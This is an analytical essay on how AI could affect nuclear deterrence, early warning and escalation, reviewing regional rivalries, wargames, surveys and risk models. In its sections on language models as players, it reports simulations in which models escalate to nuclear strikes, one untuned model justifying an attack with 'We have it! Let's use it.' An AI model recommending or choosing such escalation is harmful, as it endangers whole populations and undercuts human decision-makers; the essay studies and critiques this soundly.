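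*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, so they have good reason not to build an automated retaliation system. But the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs one to deter attacks. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose adopting one but warn that other states may see an advantage in it.

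### Better information and more time

AI could also make Petrov's job easier. Agahi describes software that compares the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier missile launches, and software that detects unusual sensor readings that suggest faulty equipment. These are promising tasks for machine learning because they require examples of missile tests and broken sensors, which exist, rather than examples of nuclear attacks. In the peacetime example, cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that a single alarm signals a real attack from 1 to 9 per cent. Adding a second sensor that shares a tenth of the first one's false alarms would have the same effect.

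Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the attack, and sending the launch order takes another 10. The leader then has 10 minutes to decide, or 15 if AI halves the time analysts need. The benefit disappears if the government uses the saved time to launch sooner, or if the opponent moves its missiles closer.

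In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker argued that AI was appropriate for almost all of nuclear command, control and communications, except authorising weapons release without human supervision. That goes too far, because using software to advise on an enemy's intentions raises the difficulties that SIPRI's June 2025 paper describes, whereas using it to identify a broken sensor only requires a correct result about the sensor.

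Better software can make the whole warning system worse if people check its alarms less carefully. Suppose that today's sensor gives one false alarm in 27 years and officers catch 99 per cent of false alarms. One then reaches the leader about once in 2,700 years. A new program cuts false alarms to one in 270 years, but officers come to trust it and catch only 80 per cent of them. A false alarm then reaches the leader about once in 1,400 years, nearly twice as often as before. With the new program, fewer false alarms reach the leader only if officers still catch more than 90 per cent of them. False alarms would also be so rare that most officers would never see one in their career.

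## Comparing how rival states in different regions would react

The same false alarm is more dangerous in a state with a few exposed missiles than in one whose submarines would survive an attack. Boulanin and colleagues designed SIPRI's project around differences of this kind. Their main hypothesis was that military AI would affect strategic stability and nuclear risk differently from one region to another, depending on several factors:

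- the size and quality of the conventional and nuclear forces on each side;
- how fast each side adopts new technology;
- geography and political tensions;
- whether the rivals are technological equals;
- how mature their strategic relationship is.

### Stronger and weaker sides

Suppose a large state has 400 nuclear missiles and its small rival has 40, each with one warhead. Without AI, the large state could destroy 32 of the 40 in a surprise attack. With AI that tracks missiles better, it could destroy 38, leaving two. The small state's leaders would then have a reason to fire early in a crisis or to build more missiles.

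If the small state had the software instead, it could find all 400 of its rival's missiles but still destroy no more than 40, so the large state would have no new reason to fear a first strike. AI would help the small state more by planning its launchers' movements so that satellites miss them. If that raised the number of launchers surviving a strike from two back to eight, it would restore the earlier balance.

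Boulanin and colleagues similarly argued that a dominant power can undermine a weaker state's deterrent by using AI to improve its forces, while the weaker state can use AI to make both sides vulnerable again. They thought AI need not be destabilising between rivals with similar forces, and could even make their relationship more stable.

There are exceptions. The stronger state may not accept being vulnerable again, and may buy better sensors or missile defences. The weaker state may choose a dangerous remedy, such as automating its launch orders, which would discourage an attack but add the risk of a launch by mistake.

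### What a state that fears for its deterrent might do

Boulanin and colleagues listed five possible reactions. One is to join the competition in AI, perhaps by rushing unsafe software into service. The other four concern nuclear forces and the rules for using them. The researchers described workshop participants' views on these in words, without numerical probabilities.

A state could build up or modernise its arsenal, especially if it cannot match its rival's AI. Boulanin and colleagues noted that Russian experts had openly discussed this, and thought India, Pakistan and North Korea might be tempted too. This is probably the most likely of the four responses, because these states already know how to build missiles, but it is also the hardest to trace to AI, because governments enlarge arsenals for many reasons.

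A state could change its doctrine, or policy on when to use nuclear weapons. China and India have promised not to use them first, and workshop participants discussed whether either might abandon that promise. One expert at the Beijing workshop argued that American advances had not yet had a major effect on China's policy. But if AI let the United States strike repeatedly before China could respond, China's second strike would become a "third strike", and China would have to take countermeasures in advance. Boulanin and colleagues thought Russia was likely to adopt a more offensive posture.

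Raising the alert level would let a state launch sooner but leave its leaders less time to think. Some participants thought fear of AI alone was unlikely to make a state do this, and found such a move credible mainly where relations were already getting dramatically worse.

Full automation of nuclear launch seemed unlikely for any major nuclear-armed state. Participants saw general agreement that giving up human control would be morally wrong, and Boulanin and colleagues added that a failure could be catastrophic. It seemed easier to imagine North Korea threatening automatic retaliation to deter an attack on its leaders. Su and colleagues point to a less extreme option, launch on warning, in which humans still decide but have very little time to do so.

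### The United States, Russia and China

The factors vary widely between the four main pairs of rivals:

| Rivals | Balance of forces | Military AI | Geography | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Similar nuclear arsenals; the United States is stronger in conventional forces | The United States leads | Long distances between the two, but forces close together in Europe and the Arctic | Decades of arms control, now mostly lapsed |
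| United States and China | The United States has far more nuclear weapons | The United States leads; China wants to overtake it | Forces operate close to China's coast | Little nuclear arms control; an AI dialogue agreed in 2026 |
| India and Pakistan | Similar nuclear arsenals; India is stronger in conventional forces | Both started late; India is ahead | Shared border and very short missile flight times | Repeated armed clashes; some unofficial talks |
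| North Korea against South Korea and the United States | North Korea has a small nuclear arsenal; South Korea relies on American protection | North Korea is far behind | Seoul lies close to the border | No peace treaty since the Korean War |

Russia's large arsenal makes it less vulnerable than a state with 40 missiles. Its experts worry more about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. In 2014 the Pentagon launched its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. Boulanin and colleagues cite a report that Russia intended to respond with an American strategy from the 1950s, when Washington relied on tactical nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces.

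They also suggest that American progress in AI may be one reason for Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. That is possible, but American missile defence is enough to explain Poseidon without AI.

The contrast between stronger and weaker sides fits the United States and China better. Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, wrote in Saalman's East Asian volume that China's small force of mobile missiles deters through "first-strike uncertainty", meaning that an American president cannot be sure of destroying all of them. If AI revealed their routes and launch sites, China would have to raise its alert level, and both sides would move towards striking first.

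Li's most detailed evidence was a 2017 study from the University of Missouri. Researchers trained an image-recognition program on 2,200 satellite pictures of surface-to-air missile sites. The program found such sites in China in 42 minutes, with about 90 per cent accuracy, while a person would need nearly 60 hours. But these were air-defence sites, not mobile nuclear launchers, and Li acknowledged that the program struggled with camouflage. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether China's missiles could survive an attack, though Li's use of it suggests what worries a Chinese specialist.

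Li also thought China could use AI to hide its missiles and submarines better. He saw one benefit in better American submarine detection, because a navy that can tell submarines apart is less likely to mistakenly sink one carrying nuclear missiles during a conventional war.

### India and Pakistan

The contributors to Topychkanov's South Asian volume did not expect AI to cause a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, or between India and China, in the foreseeable future. India and Pakistan had few military uses for AI at the time. But most contributors thought adding AI to the two countries' nuclear forces could affect strategic stability.

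More recent writers see the danger as more immediate. Khan (2026) argues in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that AI in conventional forces is already changing how a conflict could escalate, although it does not yet run nuclear launch systems. She points to faster weapons, less time for decisions, actions that governments can plausibly deny, and beliefs about who has the advantage. Sethi (2026) lists four ways AI could harm deterrence in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*. The first is by raising fears that retaliatory forces might not survive. These are expert judgements and do not measure any change since 2020, but they are consistent with the spread of drones and other AI-assisted weapons.

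India and Pakistan have traditionally stored their warheads apart from their missiles, which has made an accidental launch less likely. Workshop participants thought a false alarm like Petrov's was unlikely to lead to nuclear war between them outside a deep crisis, since neither country was thought to have a nuclear early-warning system or weapons ready for immediate launch. The protection from separate storage is weakening because both countries are working on nuclear forces at sea, and a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads.

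India also has to deter China, so an analyst who studies only India and Pakistan can overlook why a build-up between them began. Suppose the United States improves its tracking of Chinese missiles and China builds more of them. India then buys satellites and software to watch the larger Chinese force. Pakistan cannot be sure that India will use them only to watch China, so it builds more missiles too.

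### The Korean peninsula

North Korea has nuclear weapons but weaker technology than South Korea. Su Fei, also writing in Saalman's volume, described South Korean plans for a military unit called Dronebot Jeontudan, whose drones would watch North Korean nuclear and missile sites and could attack in swarms during a war. South Korea had defensive reasons for wanting drones, including better surveillance of steep mountains and a way to respond to small provocations without losing soldiers. But the same unit could convince North Korea's leaders that their deterrent was in danger. In a brief listed in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's series *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, Suon Choi argues that South Korea's rapid adoption of military AI is transforming the peninsula's strategic landscape.

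Su Fei thought AI might help North Korean hackers find unknown flaws in South Korean and American computer systems. If they compromised American nuclear command, South Korea could lose confidence in America's promise of nuclear protection.

A participant in the Beijing workshop said that every state in the region could count as the equivalent of a nuclear power, because each affects strategic stability. This exaggerates, because South Korea cannot order a nuclear strike, but an analysis that excluded it would miss much of the technology that North Korea has reason to fear.

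The expectation that North Korea might threaten automatic retaliation has proved partly correct. In September 2022 the country adopted a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would start the launch, so officers could launch the strike without AI by following an order given in advance.

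### How governments talk about AI

Most early research inferred AI's effect on deterrence from the technology's features. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023) instead compares how Americans and Russians talk about AI. This is a useful addition because a state can react only to what its leaders believe a rival's AI can do. The paper's definition of strategic stability, the absence of incentives for armed conflict between nuclear powers, is broader than SIPRI's, so the two sets of findings are not directly comparable.

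Alice Saltini's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications: P5 Perspectives* (2023) is a study for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank. It covers the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is useful for comparing the American rivalries with Russia and China, but it cannot test the regional hypothesis in South Asia or Korea because it does not cover India, Pakistan or North Korea.

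Official statements can also be a poor guide to how rivals will behave. Saalman observes that the United States shapes its nuclear forces in response to the technology China and Russia are developing as well as their stated doctrines. If Washington gives limited weight to China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, repeating the promise may do little to calm a crisis. Analysts therefore need to compare what governments say with what they buy and what their rivals believe.

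### Assuming that every state reasons like Washington

Western studies of AI in early warning often focus on false positives, which are alarms when there is no attack. Chinese and Russian experts also fear false negatives, which are attacks their sensors miss. Saalman links this fear to fast, precise and stealthy American weapons, and expects it to encourage China to automate more.

A government that mainly fears false alarms will set its software to ignore faint signals and give people time to check the rest, but one that mainly fears missing an attack will want to be alerted to faint signals and may accept more false alarms. An analyst who assumes that China shares the American priority of avoiding false alarms could wrongly predict that it will keep machine learning out of early warning.

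The same mistake can obscure how conventional weapons affect nuclear risk. An American planner may see a fast conventional missile as a way to avoid using a nuclear one, but Chinese and Russian experts at SIPRI's workshops saw such missiles as a threat to their countries' nuclear forces and command systems.

Misjudging a rival can also start a cycle of reactions. American officials have claimed that Russia plans to use a nuclear weapon early in a war to force its opponent to stop. This belief contributed to the 2018 US decision to introduce low-yield nuclear weapons, although some analysts denied that Russia had any such plan. If engineers build the American belief into software that predicts Russian behaviour, the software will keep producing warnings about a strategy that may not exist.

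Topychkanov explains that Indian and Pakistani researchers generally avoid writing about nuclear use or security failures in their own countries because it could seem to expose weaknesses. A foreign analyst might mistake this silence for a lack of concern, but an Indian minister warned in 1988, ten years before India's nuclear weapon tests, that command systems were in danger of becoming increasingly automated. Indian authors also object to "South Asia" as a frame for studying nuclear stability because it leaves out China, their greatest nuclear concern.

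Analysts can make the opposite mistake and attribute every difference to national culture. If the United States had only a small force of mobile missiles, an American strategist would probably share Li's worries.

### Whether the regional hypothesis has held up

The general hypothesis is almost impossible to disprove, because no two regions are alike and an analyst can use some combination of the factors to explain almost any outcome afterwards. The narrower claim that AI is more destabilising between unequal rivals than between equal ones is easier to test, but the evidence up to late 2026 does not settle it.

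Some of the reactions that Boulanin and colleagues described have occurred, but it is not clear that AI caused them. China, India and Pakistan were already enlarging their arsenals when SIPRI published its report in 2020. In November 2024, Russia revised its nuclear doctrine, adding a mass launch of aircraft, missiles and drones across its border to the conditions for nuclear use. The war in Ukraine is a more obvious reason for that change than American AI. China and India have not formally abandoned their no-first-use policies, and there is no public evidence that any state has raised its alert level because of a rival's AI.

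Pairs of rivals are a better unit of analysis than regions because the United States is involved in three of the four pairs in the table, and China affects India's plans as well as America's. Even within a pair, an analyst has to specify which forces are equal. India and Pakistan have similar nuclear arsenals but unequal conventional forces, so the narrower claim's prediction depends on which forces the analyst compares.

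Analysts can test the claim more strictly by predicting what form a reaction would take. If China's main fear were AI-assisted tracking of its mobile missiles, it would probably spend heavily on decoys, concealment and unpredictable movement. In 2021, researchers using satellite images found that China was building hundreds of missile silos, which cannot move and are easy to locate. Fear of tracking may have made China less willing to depend on mobile missiles, but China could also have built the silos to overwhelm American missile defences or to have more missiles ready to launch.

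## Testing the claims with games, surveys and probability models

Analysts debating why China built its silos at least know that the silos exist. They have much less evidence on whether AI has made nuclear war more likely. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear use had been the same every year, it could have been one in a million, or as high as 3.6 per cent, which would still have left a one in twenty chance of 81 years without nuclear use. Nobody could detect the effect of a few years of AI in that record.

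Researchers instead play out imaginary crises with people or language models, ask experts for probabilities, or break one route to war into steps and estimate the probability of each.

### Human players

In a wargame, players read about a crisis and decide what their side will do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) describes one with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president and recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The team then has to plan a response.

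The researchers told randomly chosen teams that the weapon was highly accurate and told the rest that it was not. This had no detectable effect on what the teams recommended, but they did respond to whether China wanted to escalate or to keep things as they were. The main strength of such games is that researchers can change one detail and run the crisis again, which they cannot do with real crises.

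Games are bad at measuring how often rare events happen. If one team in a thousand would start a nuclear war, a game with 48 teams would show no such case about 95 per cent of the time. The 48-team game here also had no nuclear options. Players know that nobody will die, and few of them will ever face such a decision in office. Their arguments can be more useful than their final choices, because players may raise points that analysts have missed, as happened in RAND's workshops.

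### Language models as players

A language model can play the same game thousands of times cheaply. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams in their game, and the models were poor substitutes for human players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ statistically significantly from those of the teams of human experts. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. With only 48 human teams, the study could also have missed fairly large differences. The simulated players hardly disagreed in their discussions, and describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

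*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested what five models would do if they made the decisions themselves. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers did ten runs per model in each of three scenarios and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. With GPT-3.5, the average score rose from 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without conflict. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when.

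Nuclear actions were rare in all but one model. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose none, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose them about 0.2 per cent of the time or less. The exception was a raw version of GPT-4, without the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, and it once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

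### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead opposing nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

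In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne ranked from complete surrender (−95) to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers. Payne also gave actions at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally turning into more extreme ones. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

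The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels on this scale. Each model has 14 cases, 12 from games against the other models and two from playing both sides of a game against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or above: nuclear signals, such as saying that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or above: Payne's "tactical use" | 86% | 79% | 64% |
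| 850 or above: threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000: strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These results are easy to misreport because Payne uses 95 per cent for two different things. In 95 per cent of games both sides sent nuclear signals, which can mean no more than a public warning. He also writes that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning that at least one side reached 450 or above. The option at 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats. A model that threatened cities without firing anything would therefore count as having used tactical weapons. Most games probably included a nuclear strike, but the 95 per cent figure does not establish how many.

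Strategic nuclear war occurred in three cases. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and a series of tactical strikes, respectively, but the accident rule escalated each choice to all-out war.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. The rules offer a simpler explanation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and territory decided who won, so a concession almost always made a player's position worse. The same rule makes it less surprising that nuclear strikes rarely frightened opponents into backing down. They did so after four of the 28 actions at 450 or above for which Payne could measure a response. (Elsewhere he puts the rate at 18 per cent,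 one of several places where his counts disagree.)

### The effect of deadlines

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It took actions at level 450 or above in one of six open-ended cases and in all eight with a deadline. The average level of its actions rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 with a deadline, while Claude's and Gemini's averages hardly changed. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

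Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the stories that came with them. Two of the four stories with a deadline also threatened the player's country or government with destruction. In one of these, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". A contest over mineral deposits is a cleaner test of the deadlines' effect, because nobody's survival was at stake. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 won everything. In one such game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

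Even this result depends on an unrealistic rule. The game ended on turn 15, so the opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned the danger of retaliation in its written reasoning, but the scoring did not count it. A president who ordered the same strike would have to deal with the consequences. Payne's advice to test models under different time limits is still good, because a test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look much more restrained.

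### What the games tell someone choosing an adviser

Prompts alone cannot explain the results of these games. Payne accepts that his Cold War setting may have influenced the models, but points out that they behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. Rivera and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-4 nearly the same prompts, and one never chose a nuclear action while the other often did. The text on which developers trained the models probably matters too. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, and that models may have picked up this emphasis, but they did not test the idea.

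Both influences matter to anyone considering a model as an adviser, because a military staff would also be writing prompts for a model trained on such text. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* gives the best evidence of how much the answers vary. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and some of the wording. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject, since Rivera and colleagues list it among the companies building military decision tools for the US government, but the researchers have published their prompts and the answers.

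In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, which an officer who asked only once would not see. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee caution.

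The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real policy, since a quarter of the answers for China in one sample mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

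Much of the difference between these low rates of nuclear use and Payne's results comes from what each study counts. The benchmark counts single answers, whereas Payne counts whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 choices on average. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, nearly half of all games would include one. Similarly, a staff that consulted a model hundreds of times during a crisis could be advised to launch a nuclear strike at least once, even if each answer had only a small chance of recommending it.

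A fixed list of answers can also make a model look less cooperative than it is. In a small check, some questions included the option "None of the above". On arms control, 14 of 24 answers were "None of the above" rather than "cooperate" or "do not cooperate", and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

None of these studies measured whether a model's advice brings people closer to using nuclear weapons. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and the experiments on automation bias asked people to identify aircraft, not to manage a crisis. A more useful study would have experts play through a simulated nuclear crisis, with a model advising a randomly chosen half of the teams. The study should use the exact product under consideration, not a public version.

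### Asking experts for probabilities

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, an interactive summary from Open Nuclear Network, reports on a survey of 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Researchers asked them how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. The summary puts the general public's estimate at 10 per cent.

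The participants took the task seriously. According to Open Nuclear Network (2024), the median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. But nobody can check their forecasts in the usual way. Superforecasters earn the title by answering many questions that resolve fairly soon, such as who will win an election. This question will resolve only once, and if no such catastrophe happens by 2045, the result will hardly show which group was better, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the experts gave it 95 per cent.

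The gap between the groups suggests how uncertain their estimates are. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) interprets disagreement in the same way. It describes a pilot study that measured how far skilled forecasters and subject experts agreed on the chance of nuclear use and of further escalation. By that standard, a fivefold gap between careful people answering the same question is large. If AI or any other cause changed the risk by a fifth, that change would be much smaller than the disagreement about the initial level of risk.

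The headline figures cover nuclear war from any cause, so they do not isolate the effect of AI. Questions about particular policies are more useful for analysing AI. The experts expected fail-safe reviews to reduce the likelihood of a catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the superforecasters by 10 per cent. If those figures applied directly to the medians, the experts' 5 per cent would fall to 4 and the superforecasters' 1 per cent to 0.9. Researchers could ask about AI in the same way, by having participants estimate the chance of a catastrophe if every nuclear-armed state used machine learning in early warning by 2035, and again if none did. The answers would still be opinions, but participants would have to say whether AI raises or lowers the risk, and by how much.

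### Multiplying the steps to a mistaken launch

The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to examine the methods used to assess nuclear risk. Their first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), sets out the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches and discusses publicly known assumptions behind American strategy. Their second report, published under the same title (2024), examines the role that such assumptions and methods may play in that strategy. Only an abbreviated version of the second report is public, so outsiders cannot see all of the reasoning behind it.

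One way to estimate the risk of war is to divide a route to it into steps, estimate how likely each step is and multiply the estimates. In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published such a model for the United States and Russia. It combined the probability of a crisis, the rate of false alarms and the chance that leaders would launch missiles in response to a false alarm.

A simpler version with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose a state has five serious false alarms a year. Each has a 0.02 chance of falling during a crisis, which is about right if the state spends a week a year in crisis. If one does, there is a 0.01 chance that the state's leaders believe it, and if they believe it, there is a 0.01 chance that they launch.

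5 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year

Now suppose AI halves the number of false alarms, but leaders become three times as likely to believe the ones that remain. The risk rises by half, to 1.5 in 100,000. If leaders become only twice as likely to believe an alarm, the risk stays the same. AI could also affect the other two steps. Faster conventional forces might make crises more common, and faster analysis might give leaders more time to reconsider before launching.

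| Assumed effect of AI | False alarms a year | Falls in a crisis | Leaders believe it | Leads to launch | Mistaken launches per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Half the alarms, belief twice as likely | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Half the alarms, belief three times as likely | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Half the alarms, belief twice as likely, more time to reconsider | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
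| Half the alarms, belief twice as likely, twice as much time in crisis | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |

The figure of 1 in 100,000 means very little, because if each of the four estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the true answer could lie anywhere between one in a billion and one in ten. The steps are also not independent. If false alarms were ten times as frequent during a crisis as at other times, about 17 per cent of them would fall in the one week of crisis instead of 2 per cent, and the result would be more than eight times as high.

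To tell whether AI raises or lowers the risk from false alarms, an analyst needs to know only how much AI multiplies the figure for each of the four steps, not the starting figures themselves. The risk rises if the product of the four multipliers is more than one and falls if it is less. In the third row of the table, the multipliers are 0.5, 1, 3 and 1. Their product is 1.5, so the risk rises.

That makes the problem smaller, but nobody has published measurements of these multipliers. A developer could estimate the first by running old and new software on the same satellite and radar recordings.

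The answer in this example depends on whether the multiplier for belief is two or three, but that multiplier is much harder to measure. A fail-safe review could count how often officers and leaders believe false alarms planted in exercises. But by a standard statistical formula, reliably distinguishing a rate of 2 per cent from one of 3 per cent would take about 3,800 planted alarms for each rate, and after the first few dozen, participants would expect every alarm to be planted. Larger differences, like the one between cadets and civilians in the aircraft experiments, would be easier to detect. The remaining multipliers depend on how governments behave in future crises, which no exercise can measure directly.

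The survey's 1 per cent chance by 2045 works out at roughly 1 in 2,100 a year, about 50 times the chain's result, even though the survey counted only wars with at least 10 million deaths. The chain's invented numbers may be far too low, or most of the danger may come from routes it leaves out, such as a losing state that deliberately fires first or an air strike that hits shared equipment. Each route would need its own chain, and AI might raise the result in one and lower it in another.
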